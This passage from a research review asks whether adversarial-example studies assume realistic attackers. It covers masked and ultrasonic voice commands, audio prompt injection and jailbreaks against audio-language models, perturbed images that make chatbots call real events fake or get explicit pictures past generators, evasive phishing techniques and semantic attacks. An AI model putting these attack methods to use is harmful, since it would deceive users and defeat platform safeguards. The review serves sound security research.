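| Which of these two is the original? (correct) | 50% by chance | 82% | 66% |
| Are these two recordings identical? (yes) | 85% | 24% | 76% |

Qin and colleagues consider the first question closest to a real attack, and on that question the difference between 23% and 19% was not statistically significant. Listeners who heard both versions could tell them apart somewhat better than chance. Some of what they heard may have been sound above the masking threshold, which the procedure penalises but does not forbid.

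Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, compared the loudness and audibility of the changes made by two attacks. The recording was on average 23 dB louder than the change in their attack with an L2 penalty, but only 7 dB louder in their attack with masking, so the masked change had very roughly 37 times as much power. Yet their 25 listeners judged recordings with the louder, masked change clean in 36% of cases, compared with 14% for the quieter change. They judged unaltered recordings clean in 82% of cases, so masking was far from perfect. Still, the masking threshold was clearly a better guide to what people notice than the L2 norm.

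Engineers can also use the model for defence. A system can discard sound below the threshold before transcribing, because people cannot hear it anyway. Schönherr and colleagues tried this by passing their attacks through MP3 compression. The system no longer transcribed the hidden command correctly, but it did not recover the original words either. The researchers expect that a recogniser trained on compressed sound would still have weaknesses, but that attackers would have to make audible changes to exploit them. This defence helps if somebody is there to hear those changes.

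### From sound files to real rooms

Many attacks on voice assistants would have to travel from a loudspeaker to a microphone, and echoes, background noise and the equipment alter the sound on the way. Qin and colleagues simulated rooms of many shapes, and their masked attacks never worked in them. They then designed changes to survive a range of simulated rooms, which raised the success rate to about 63%, but every listener heard noise. Adding the masking penalty lowered success to about 50%, and 83% of listeners still reported noise, compared with 6% for unaltered recordings. These attacks did not fully work when played through real air.

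Ettenhofer and colleagues had even less success in a real office. With the loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone, all four of their attacks had word error rates of at least 94%, and none produced the full target sentence. When they tuned the attack to that room's echo, it succeeded in 8.4% of attempts with one short phrase. They credit Schönherr's group with later attacks that worked through the air. In these experiments, attackers could make a change that was hard to hear or one that still worked when played in a room, but they could not reliably achieve both at once.

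Attackers can hide a change more easily if they can choose the covering sound. Xu, Zhu and Yang (2022), in *Disappeared Command*, generated the disguised command first and then searched for music to mask it, reversing the usual order. The commands fooled commercial speech services in 81.57% of cases without music and in 69.27% with it. Most volunteers could not clearly make out the command under the music. Schönherr and colleagues similarly advise using music or birdsong, because the attacker is usually free to choose the recording. That freedom conflicts with premise 4, under which someone else has chosen the starting point.

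### Unintelligible commands and inaudible ones

Two earlier attacks illustrate the difference between hearing a sound and understanding it. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, published in 2016, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues built sounds with the acoustic features that a recogniser extracts from speech. The recogniser received a command, while most people heard only noise. The noise is easy to hear, and Schönherr and colleagues point out that it might make a thoughtful listener suspicious. Whether it does depends on the setting, since people might ignore a burst of static from a television but question the same burst in a quiet office.

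DolphinAttack, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2017, sends commands as ultrasound, above the 20,000 Hz or so at which human hearing ends. It works because a microphone's output is not exactly proportional to the sound that reaches it. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sirens' Whisper*, write the output for an incoming sound s as:

output = k₁ × s + k₂ × s² + …

If the strength of an ultrasonic tone rises and falls in the pattern of a spoken command, the squared term contains that pattern at ordinary speech frequencies, so the device records a command that nobody in the room could hear.

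The ultrasound can be extremely powerful and still count as inaudible, because the formula for the absolute threshold gives 160 dB at 20,000 Hz. A norm ball cannot describe this attack, since there is no original recording to measure a distance from, even though the attack meets the aim of going unnoticed better than most attacks inside the ball do. Its limits are practical. Schönherr and colleagues note that the attacker has to tailor the signal to a particular microphone, and Xu and colleagues add that the attack has a short range and needs special equipment.

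### Voice agents and the people beside them

Audio-language models process sound directly, without a separate program to transcribe it. Some run voice agents, which can search the web, send messages or change phone settings when a user asks. An attacker can make such an agent act by giving it a command the user doesn't notice.

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an outsider who tampers with a recording, such as a song or a meeting, that the user later gives to the assistant. The attacker has a reason to hide the change because the user is present and might become suspicious. The attack assumes knowledge of the model's parameters. When tested on user requests that were not used to design the attack, its average success rate across thirteen models ranged from 79% to 96%, depending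 on the misbehaviour. Changes designed on openly available models also made three commercial agents from Microsoft and Mistral misuse their tools in 41% to 65% of attempts.

Chen and colleagues decided against masking because earlier research had shown that simple filtering removes masked changes. Instead, they shaped the change to resemble the echo of a room. They evaluated the results with computed measures rather than human listeners. On one of these, a speech-quality score, their attack reached 3.16, compared with 2.23 for an attack that used an L2 penalty. However, they compared their attack with an echoing version of the original, so the score does not reflect the echo itself. Someone who knew the original might well notice the echo, but a user who had only the altered recording would more likely assume it was made in an echoing room.

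In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did test what people noticed. In their attack, an attacker near the user plays a command while the user is talking to the agent. They argue that an attack people can clearly perceive has less practical value, which is premise 2 applied to voice agents. They tried ten kinds of sound on eleven models, including Gemini 3 Pro and the audio version of GPT-4o, and counted how often the model followed the attacker's command in a simulated environment.

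| Kind of sound | Examples | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Inaudible | ultrasound, very high frequencies | 71–82% |
| Audible but hard to recognise as speech | pulses, scrambled speech, whispers | 6–76% |
| Audible speech that is hard to follow | foreign language, dialect, fast speech | 42–72% |

Commands in a foreign language succeeded 72% of the time, slightly more often than one of the two inaudible methods. They also remained more effective at distances of several metres, because inaudible signals weaken more noticeably as they travel.

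The researchers then had 20 volunteers from their laboratory use a commercial AI smartphone while attacks played at times unknown to them. They recorded separately whether each volunteer noticed something odd and whether the volunteer understood it. The volunteers seldom noticed the inaudible attacks, which succeeded about 60% of the time. They often noticed the pulses and similar sounds. With dialects and other confusing speech, they might notice a voice but not understand what it was asking for, so an attack could succeed even when they heard it.

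An inaudible command can still have consequences that the user sees. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, the models carried out the user's own request 76% of the time without an attack, but only 25% of the time under attack, and 12% under the ultrasonic attack. A user who asks for the weather and doesn't get it has a reason to look at the phone, whatever they heard. The study did not measure how often these failures made users suspicious.

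Software can detect some attacks that people cannot hear. Liu and colleagues built a defence that separates overlapping sounds and checks whether a second speaker is giving instructions. The very-high-frequency attack, which people were least likely to hear, was among the easiest for the defence to stop. Its success rate fell from 71% to 2%, while that of the foreign-language attack fell only from 72% to 29%. However, the defence also raised false alarms for 35% of harmless requests when the background was an office meeting.

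*A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) shows how much an attacker gives up by staying quiet. The researchers added misleading speech to videos, then questioned Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that processes sound and pictures, about the videos. Sixteen people rated whether they noticed the added voice and how much of it they understood.

| Volume setting of the added speech | Noticed | Every word understood | Attack success |
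|---|---|---|---|
| Muted | – | – | 18.3% |
| 0.05 | 22.7% | 0% | 21.9% |
| 0.25 | 69.6% | 4.3% | 32.3% |
| 2 | 100% | 82.6% | 54.7% |

Even when the speech was silent (first row), the model gave the wrong answer the attacker wanted in 18.3% of cases. Speech that everyone noticed raised that rate by 36 percentage points, compared with less than four for speech that people usually missed. An attacker who expects nobody to be listening would therefore use louder speech.

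### Jailbreaks that anyone can hear

Some attackers are the only people who hear their attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse, and the person who speaks it is usually the model's user. Chen and colleagues write that such an attacker has "minimal need for perceptual stealth". They compare their attack with nine earlier ones on audio-language models, eight of which are jailbreaks, and rate none of the nine as fully imperceptible.

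*Now You Hear Me* (2026) tests jailbreaks that rely on how a request sounds, with harmful requests put into stories and spoken in particular styles. In a small test, people recorded 20 of these requests, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash complied more often with the styled speech than with plain speech or text. The absolute rates are uncertain with only 20 requests, but the ordering matched the results with synthetic voices. Because the requests were ordinary audible speech, a masking threshold would not have usefully limited them.

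Jailbreaks can also be silent. Ling and colleagues delivered them at frequencies near the upper edge of hearing, and commercial models answered instead of refusing in up to 94% of attempts. In a controlled test, listeners could not distinguish the attack from background sound alone. The attack had to be silent because the researchers assumed that the attacker was using somebody else's device with its owner nearby. An attacker using their own phone could have spoken the same prompt aloud.

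## Whether real attackers need to go unnoticed

Premise 2 is that attackers need to go unnoticed. As with the voice attacks, whether they do depends on who can see or hear the attack and what those people would do about it. Gilmer and colleagues examined a dozen scenarios with this in mind and found none in which the attack had to be indistinguishable from an original. Researchers have since proposed stronger cases for hiding, and security companies have shared some evidence of what attackers do.

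### Five action spaces

Gilmer and colleagues use "action space" to mean the set of inputs an attacker may submit. They describe five action spaces, which differ in whether the attacker must start from a given input and in what the finished input must achieve.

| Action space | Starting point | What the finished input must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given | Look the same as the original to a person comparing them | None found |
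| Content-preserving perturbation | Given | Keep the same content, however visible the change | Pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | Seem like a real input to a person | Disguise that gets past guards |
| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | Carry a certain kind of content or perform a function | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | Nothing beyond fooling the model | Unlocking a stolen phone |

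The rule that changes must be small most closely matches the indistinguishable perturbation, where people can't tell the changed input from the original. Gilmer and colleagues also allow for a weaker requirement, in which an attack benefits from being harder to distinguish but can still succeed if some people notice the difference.

An attacker who must preserve existing content has less freedom than one who only has to include certain content. A pirate has to show a particular sports match, whereas a spammer can write any message that advertises the product. With malware, human perception may not matter, because the file only has to run and do its damage.

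Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers who justify rules for attackers on security grounds to give at least one convincing example of an attacker who would have to follow those rules. They found no such example for the rule that a perturbed input must be indistinguishable from the original.

### Accomplices, bystanders and guards

A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that compares streams with the copyrighted broadcast, but doesn't have to fool the viewers. They can see that someone has cropped the picture, put a large border round it or filmed it off a television screen, and they put up with it because they want to see the fight for free. The pirate can therefore alter the picture as much as the audience will tolerate. Gilmer and colleagues note that real pirates already make such obvious changes.

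Someone who posts intimate pictures of another person to harass them has to get past an automated filter. Most people who see the pictures are bystanders who neither help the attacker nor moderate the site. The victim has to remain recognisable for the harassment to work, but the attacker can freely alter everything else. A bystander may well report a picture, but because of what it shows rather than because it looks altered, so making the alterations invisible would give the attacker little protection.

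Attackers who must get past human guards have a real reason to avoid suspicion. Suppose several people are banned from a building and want to get any one member of the group inside. Cameras compare each face with a list of banned people. Guards at the entrances don't know the banned faces, but they check that everyone's face is visible and watch for odd behaviour. The group can send any member in any disguise that passes for a real, mostly uncovered face. The disguise can change the person's appearance completely, because the guards don't know what the person looks like without it.

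When no guards are watching a face-recognition camera, attackers can hold up anything they like to it. The recogniser is the same with or without guards, so studying the recogniser alone can't show which limit applies to attackers. Similarly, a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone with a false face has to make something that works in front of a real camera, but nobody is there to find it strange.

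A voice assistant may or may not have someone nearby who could notice an attack. An attacker might put a command to unlock the front door in a voicemail or a television advertisement. Disguising the command helps only if someone is in the room and the assistant doesn't announce that it is unlocking the door, since the announcement would alert them anyway.

### Stop signs, cheques and malware

The altered stop sign is probably the most common example in papers on small perturbations. Gilmer and colleagues ask why an attacker who wanted driverless cars to crash at a junction would bother with a subtle perturbation. Designing one takes expertise, and it may fail on the model in a particular car. It also has to work in different light and from different angles and distances. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every model, because it leaves no sign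 to detect. An attacker could also cover the sign with a bag or a picture of another sign. Even the physical stop-sign attacks that Evtimov and colleagues had demonstrated were far from subtle.

Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions are missing a sign. A driverless car has to handle these situations safely, and being able to do so also gives it some protection against tampered signs. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a sign detector would be worth having if it resisted invisible changes but made more mistakes on ordinary signs.

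Some face recognition systems check visitors against a list of people allowed to enter. Earlier researchers designed glasses that made a face recognition system misidentify the wearer as someone else. If a guard is present, the attacker must also fool the guard, who may compare the visitor with the matched photograph. A good prosthetic mask could fool both the system and the guard, so an attacker with the choice would prefer it to the glasses. The mask has to change the attacker's face enormously, because the guard must see the other person.

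For some frauds, an invisible change would help the defender. One proposed attack alters a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount than is written on it. A bank teller who looks at the picture of the cheque still reads the original amount, sees that the transaction doesn't match and reverses it. A traditional forgery, which also changes what the teller reads, might go undetected for longer.

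The same applies to an altered licence plate that makes a traffic camera read the wrong number. Anyone fined by mistake can challenge the fine, and whoever then reviews the photograph will read the true number. Gilmer and colleagues grant that the driver has a reason to keep the plate looking normal in case the police pull the car over. But they expect drivers to choose something that also defeats human reviewers, such as a clear spray meant to overexpose the plate in photographs, a retractable cover or fake mud.

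Malware authors control the whole file and have no reason to keep it similar to an earlier version. Gilmer and colleagues point out that sophisticated malware authors already produce viruses that encrypt their harmful code and vary the code that decrypts it, so each copy can differ greatly from the last while doing the same damage. Some researchers nevertheless designed defences on the assumption that the attacker starts from a randomly chosen malicious file and changes only a few of the features the detector examines. That restriction makes the defences easier to test, but Gilmer and colleagues found it implausible that malware authors would obey it.

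### Hiding as an advantage

Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable attack may give the attacker better deniability and keep working for longer. Both advantages can be large. If someone knocks down a stop sign, human drivers will notice and a road crew will put it back. A sign that looks normal to people but that cars misread might stay up for weeks, and investigators might blame the cars.

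A simple calculation shows how much a patient attacker could gain. Suppose that each use of an attack succeeds with probability s, and that each time there is a separate probability d that someone notices and puts a stop to it. The attacker can use it 1/d times on average, so:

average number of successes = s / d

Suppose a crude attack works 90% of the time and people notice it half the time, while a subtle attack works only 30% of the time but people notice it once in a hundred uses. The crude attack succeeds 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times on average by the time people first notice it, and the subtle one succeeds 0.3/0.01 = 30 times. An attacker who plans to repeat the attack should choose the subtle one unless it is far harder to develop. Someone who needs to unlock one stolen phone, with nobody watching, should choose the crude one.

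A defence that stops every subtle attack makes the system safe only if attackers have to hide. If hiding is just an advantage, the patient attacker in the example switches to the crude attack and still expects 1.8 successes. The defence has prevented most of the harm, so it may well be worthwhile, but it has not secured the system. Gilmer and colleagues stress that an attacker who can't succeed with an indistinguishable change can try a more visible one or a different starting point.

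### Adverts and trusted chatbots

Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) answered Gilmer and colleagues in *AdVersarial* with a case where they considered the small-change rule "entirely appropriate". Some ad-blockers use image recognition to find and hide advertisements on web pages. Their opponents are the websites and advertising networks that lose money. The blocker runs on the user's computer, so an advertising network can download it and study the model inside. The network has to get particular adverts past the blocker and can't keep drawing new ones until one gets through. It also doesn't want users to notice the trick.

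Tramèr and colleagues altered adverts, ordinary page content, and the small logos that disclose advertising. They misled all seven visual ad detectors they tested, with success rates of 100%. In one attack, a Facebook user posted an altered picture that made an ad blocker hide another user's harmless post.

This is a good example of premise 4, since the attacker starts from a particular advert, but a weaker example of premise 2. People who have installed an ad-blocker will notice that they are looking at an advert, whether or not they notice the perturbation. The ad network wants the advert to look attractive and the page to remain pleasant to use, so a faint texture that nobody minds would satisfy it, even if people could see the texture by comparing the advert with the original.

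Facebook had already found a way to evade ad-blockers without changing what users saw. Tramèr and colleagues describe how it repeatedly rewrote the page code that displays the word "Sponsored", so that blockers searching the code no longer found it. A model trained to resist small changes to pixels would have been no defence against this real attack, because no pixel had changed.

A stronger case involves AI models that answer questions about pictures. X users ask the chatbot Grok whether a photograph is genuine, and shoppers ask AI assistants to compare products. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) describes an attacker who alters a picture so that the model interprets it as something else. The user sees an ordinary photograph and a confident answer, with no sign that the answer is about a different image.

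They count an attack as successful only if the model's answer serves the attacker and the observer takes the conversation for what the attacker wants it to look like. A crude alternative, like knocking over the stop sign, would not work here. If the attacker openly replaced the photograph, the user would see that the model was talking about the wrong picture.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues took eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Moon landing and the September 11 attacks. They changed colour values by up to 8/255 to make each picture resemble the phrase "fake news" in the internal representations of publicly available models. They then asked six commercial or openly available models, none of which they had used to design the changes, whether the events were real. Claude Opus 4.6 called them fake in 37.5% of trials, GPT 5.4 in 67.5% and Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview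 in 100%.

Even here, the changes don't have to be completely invisible. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attentive users could spot some of them, especially in high-resolution pictures, but reply that fooling a fraction of users may be enough to spread a rumour or sell a bad product. They raised the limit to 32/255 for pictures of medicine boxes, whose printed text the models could read. Most users have no original to compare with the picture, so it only has to look believable, which makes it a non-suspicious input. The attacker can also choose which photograph to post.

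A model's answer can reveal an attack even when the altered image looks normal. In one trial, Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of worn-out, unbranded shoes to resemble Nike Air Jordans to an AI model. Grok recommended the shoes but called them Air Jordans, which a careful shopper would find odd. An attacker who controlled the question could reduce this risk by asking for a shorter answer.

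The shopping attacks also show why an attacker might want deniability. A seller might alter a photograph of a cheap watch so that a shopping assistant recommends it over a better one. The photograph has to look like a routine upload so that an auditor who might later inspect the listing can't easily show that the seller tampered with it. An obvious patch over the watch might fool the assistant just as well, but it would be evidence of fraud.

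Other attacks by the same researchers don't need to be subtle. They altered ten explicit photographs to resemble dolls and teddy bears, then asked three image generators to turn them into cartoons. The generators had refused every original but accepted between 70% and 100% of the altered versions, depending on the generator and the toy. The results kept the explicit content, as the attacker would want. The intended viewers are accomplices, like the boxing audience, so a visible change that preserved the content would have served them just as well.

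### What attackers of working systems do

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated possible attacks but did not report that criminals were using them. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of real attacks. The title means that attackers outside the laboratory seldom calculate gradients, which is how researchers usually find small perturbations. A search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, found no incident caused by adversarial examples.

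Later work largely agrees. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) notes a "striking absence of documented cases" in which attackers used gradient-based adversarial examples to do harm in working systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reports no concrete evidence of such attacks on software that detects network intrusions, and adds that outsiders seldom have access to the model or a way to query it. However, it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of evidence, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) also relies on them when it concludes that real attackers prefer simple techniques. These papers therefore reflect fewer independent searches for attacks than their number might suggest.

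Incident records are also biased against hidden attacks, because nobody would report a successful invisible perturbation. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it, and they call for research on how to detect such attacks after the fact. The records can show that many attackers succeed without hiding from people, which is enough to refute premise 2 as a general claim, but not how many others succeed by hiding.

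An attacker who doesn't use gradients can still make a subtle change by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges that real attackers may work this way, trying random changes and keeping the best, though the study used gradients to choose which parts of a file to change.

Attackers can be expected to use simple methods partly because these take less time and effort. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 competition to get phishing pages, which imitate a trusted company's website to steal passwords, past a detector in as few attempts as possible. The winning team needed 320 attempts but was the last to finish, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first to finish. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing and web pages. A criminal in a hurry might well have preferred the third-placed team's method.

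In a working system, attackers usually have to defeat more than one model. Apruzzese and colleagues, who include a co-author from Facebook's parent company, describe Facebook's spam detector as having four layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The early layers block large-scale attacks, including those that send many trial messages to see what gets through. Few messages reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system also doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer may not know which change to a message affected the result.

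### Phishing pages that people can see are odd

Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company whose detector uses deep learning to check whether a page resembles a known brand. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages, most of which were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers then looked closely at a sample of 100 pages to work out what had caused the uncertainty.

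*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the most common tactics were styling the company's name differently (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). Sixteen pages left out the company's name, and 13 had no logo. Any visitor could see these changes. Neither group of researchers can be sure that the attackers made them to evade the detector, since a blurry logo might just be careless work.

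Phishing is a hard test for the view that attackers needn't worry about people noticing, because the observer is the victim. Unlike a pirate's audience, which wants the attack to succeed, a phisher's victim will leave if the page looks wrong. To measure how much the visible changes weakened the attack, Yuan and colleagues showed web pages to 470 people and asked whether each page was legitimate. Half the participants saw ordinary phishing pages mixed with legitimate ones, and the other half saw evasive phishing pages instead of the ordinary ones. Everyone knew the study was about phishing, which probably made them more alert than usual.

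| Phishing page | Share of answers that recognised it as phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, with no attempt at evasion | 51% |
| Real pages that had evaded the company's detector | 63% |
| Made by the researchers: spelling mistakes added | 85% |
| Made by the researchers: new background, visible password or extra images at the foot | 50–56% |

People were more suspicious of the real evasive pages, but still fell for them 37% of the time, compared with 49% for ordinary phishing. The detector that Yuan and colleagues built for the study caught 98% of ordinary phishing pages. If attackers sent 100 ordinary pages through it, each to a different person, about two would arrive and one person would be fooled. If 100 evasive pages all got through, about 37 people would be fooled. The comparison is rough because the real pages had evaded a different detector, but the gap is wide enough to explain why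 a phisher would accept a page that looks slightly wrong to get past a filter.

The size of a change was also a poor predictor of whether people became suspicious. A new background alters far more of the page than a few misspelt words, yet people caught the misspellings much more often. Only three of the 89 explanations the researchers analysed for pages with a new background mentioned the background. Visitors judge whether a page seems like the company's website, and they expect a bank to spell its own name correctly.

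*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) tested 126 people without telling them the study was about phishing. A security company had supplied hundreds of phishing pages that got past part of its detection system. Most looked poorly made, and people easily recognised some of the poorly made ones in the test, but a few well-made pages deceived nearly everyone. Phishers therefore vary widely in how carefully they avoid human suspicion, and even careless ones can get past detection software.

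### Attackers who hide from software

In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied more recent attacks on five companies. Between January and October 2024, employees reported 5,181 emails that had passed every commercial filter and that experts confirmed were malicious. Of these, 1,551 led to working phishing pages. Every email in the sample had failed to deceive at least the person who reported it. The sample therefore leaves out the most convincing emails, but it shows in detail how attackers get past automated checks.

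Many of the tricks were visible to the recipient. At least 270 messages had a long run of blank lines and random text after the fraudulent request, which could dilute the signs that a filter looks for. Another 35 contained a QR code with stray characters before the web address. Phones ignored the extra characters and opened the page, but two of three leading email filters failed to find the link. About three quarters of the emails that led to fake login pages used Cloudflare Turnstile, a service that legitimate websites use to keep out automated visitors. A victim could pass the check and see the page, while a security scanner might detect nothing suspicious.

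These attackers typically waited about 24 days after registering a web address before sending the email, probably because filters distrust new addresses. Most of the addresses appeared in only one reported message, and small campaigns give automated systems less data to learn from. This supports the argument that attackers want their attacks to keep working for longer. They took these precautions mainly against software, but they also considered people. Some pages ran a second check for bots in the background, so victims didn't have to solve another puzzle and had less reason to be suspicious.

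One trick did resemble the perturbations in research papers. In 103 of the messages, the phishing page included code that rotated every colour by four degrees around the colour wheel, a change that Boulila and colleagues call subtle. They think it may have been meant to defeat tools that compare a page's appearance with the genuine one. The attackers didn't need gradients, because they applied the same rotation to every page. They also went outside the usual norm ball, which commonly limits changes to 8 levels out of 255. Under the standard formula for this web effect, greys don't change, but the red value of a pure blue area rises by about 17 levels.

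## Semantic attacks and whether the correct answer stays the same

A phishing page still works after all its colours move four degrees round the colour wheel, and it would still work if they moved ninety degrees. Premise 3 is that small changes, and only small changes, keep the correct answer the same. Neither part is true in general, because some large changes keep the answer the same and some small ones alter it.

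### Large changes that keep the meaning

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, tried colour shifts on photographs. They dropped the limit on distance and required only that the picture still show the same object:

find x* such that Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and F(x*) ≠ F(x)

Here Ω is what a person sees in a picture and F is the label the classifier gives it. This kind of attack is called a semantic attack. It may change an input visibly but keeps its meaning for a person.

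The attack changes colour because people name objects mainly by shape. It describes each pixel by its hue (the position on the colour wheel), its saturation (how colourful it is) and its brightness. It shifts every pixel's hue by the same random amount, shifts the saturation as little as possible, and leaves the brightness alone. It stops after 1,000 failed tries. Measured by a norm, these changes can be as large as possible. For example, a shift of a third of the wheel turns pure red into pure green, which moves two of the pixel's three colour values across their full range.

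Hosseini and Poovendran's colour-shifting attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.6% to 5.7%. A single random change of hue was enough to cause an error on more than 14% of the pictures. A network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist small changes reached only 8.4% under the attack. Training on colour-shifted pictures raised accuracy under attack to 69.1%, though Hosseini and Poovendran expect the retrained network to remain vulnerable to other semantic changes. They judged by eye that the objects were still recognisable. That is plausible for aeroplanes and frogs, but a change of hue could change the correct answer for a classifier that sorts ripe tomatoes from green ones.

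Turning a picture slightly also keeps its meaning. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture's width or height. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to:

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

The attacker therefore controls only the angle θ and the two shifts δu and δv. Engstrom and colleagues tried 31 angles and five values for each shift, which makes 775 combinations, and recorded whether any of them caused an error.

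| Pictures | Unaltered | One random change | Worst of 10 random changes | Worst of all 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99% | 94% | 73% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 61% | 20% | 3% |
| ImageNet | 76% | 63% | 48% | 31% |

The figures are the share of pictures that an ordinary network labelled correctly. An attacker who knows nothing about the network and makes ten guesses can fool it on most CIFAR-10 pictures. Following the gradient worked much worse, leaving CIFAR-10 accuracy at 63%, because the network's error rises and falls irregularly as the picture turns, so the search gets stuck. Rotation also pushes the corners of a picture out of the frame, so Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test with a black border that kept everything in view. CIFAR-10 accuracy still fell to about 7%.

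Training against small pixel changes gave almost no protection. On CIFAR-10, a network trained that way had 6% accuracy against the worst rotation and shift. On digits, such a network had 1.2% accuracy, compared with 26% for the ordinary network. Engstrom and colleagues did much better with a defence aimed at rotations. They trained networks on the worst of ten random changes and had them vote over several randomly moved copies of each picture, which raised accuracy to 98% on digits, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. Defenders can therefore protect a network against a family of large changes once they have thought of it.

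Later attackers used neural networks to make the edits. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) describes one attack that recolours a photograph with a network trained to add colour to pictures, another that gives it the texture of a different picture, and a third that makes a traffic sign look rusty. The more freely a network can redraw a picture, the less certain it is that the picture still shows the same object. Hosseini and Poovendran excluded an earlier attack based on a generative network from their definition because its natural-looking results might show a different kind of object from the original.

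Gilmer and colleagues ran a cruder test on Mądry and colleagues' defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had yet broken within its L-infinity limit of 0.3. They required only that a person could still read the digit, as a stand-in for the harasser's need to keep a victim recognisable. Their first attack changed only the background, which they defined as every pixel more than two steps from a bright one. The defence scored 0%. Their second attack drew a line across the picture at a random angle. It required no knowledge of the network, which made an error after a median of six tries.

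A larger norm ball would not have helped, because the pictures with altered backgrounds were so far from the originals in every norm that a ball big enough to include them would also have included pictures of other digits.

### Small changes that alter the meaning

Even a much smaller ball can contain other digits. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. A classifier that still labels the new picture 3 is wrong, but its answer counts as correct under the small-change rule. They call a picture an invariance adversarial example if it lies within ε of the original and people label it differently, but the model's label stays the same.

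Suppose a picture of a 3 is at an L-infinity distance of 0.35 from the nearest picture that people would call a 5, and 0.8 from the same 3 on a patterned background. With a limit of 0.3, the ball leaves out the patterned 3, so a classifier can label everything in the ball 3 and still get the patterned one wrong. With a limit of 0.4, the ball includes the 5, so a classifier that labels everything in the ball 3 gets the 5 wrong. Any limit wide enough to cover the patterned 3 also covers the 5. Tramèr and colleagues show that this problem arises whenever some picture with a different label is closer to the original, by the chosen distance, than one with the same label.

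Training against attacks makes the problem worse once the ball is too large. The training formula applies the starting point's label, 3, to every picture in the ball, so it penalizes a network for correctly calling the new picture a 5.

Tramèr and colleagues tested how often this happens by moving each original digit towards the closest training picture of a different digit, after allowing for small rotations and shifts. For the L0 norm, they copied over only as many pieces of the difference as they needed. They also altered some digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them gave the same new label.

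| Change | People agreed on a new digit | Ordinary network matched people | Network trained against L-infinity changes of 0.3 matched people |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: about 26 of 784 pixels | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| L-infinity: 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| L-infinity: 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

The last two columns cover only the pictures for which people's most common label had changed. The middle row is the fair test of the trained network, because the changes in the other rows go beyond what it was meant to resist. In that row, the trained network matched people's label on none of the pictures, and the network with no defence matched it on a third. When a member of the team altered digits by hand within a limit of 0.4, people agreed on a new label for 88% of them.

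Some defences come with a mathematical proof that accuracy can't fall below a stated level under any change within the limit. Tramèr and colleagues tested one that guaranteed at least 87% accuracy on digits at a limit of 0.4. On 100 automatically altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On 50 digits altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps the original label even when the alteration has changed which label is right.

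They also trained a series of networks against larger and larger changes. The larger the changes used in training, the less often a network's labels for the altered digits matched people's, and even networks trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. Ordinary test scores don't reveal the problem because the standard digits are all centred and upright, so the test set may contain none of the in-between shapes on which such a network fails.

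The same problem arises in photographs when the main object is small. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes an L2 change of 19, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A classifier should change its label for the pineapple but not for the noise, so no single L2 limit can be right for both.

### How people do on the standard benchmark

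The limits in those digit experiments were far looser than the 8/255 limit that researchers use for CIFAR-10. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested people at that limit in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a network that correctly labelled 73.71% of the 10,000 test pictures under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Three people then labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that the network got wrong.

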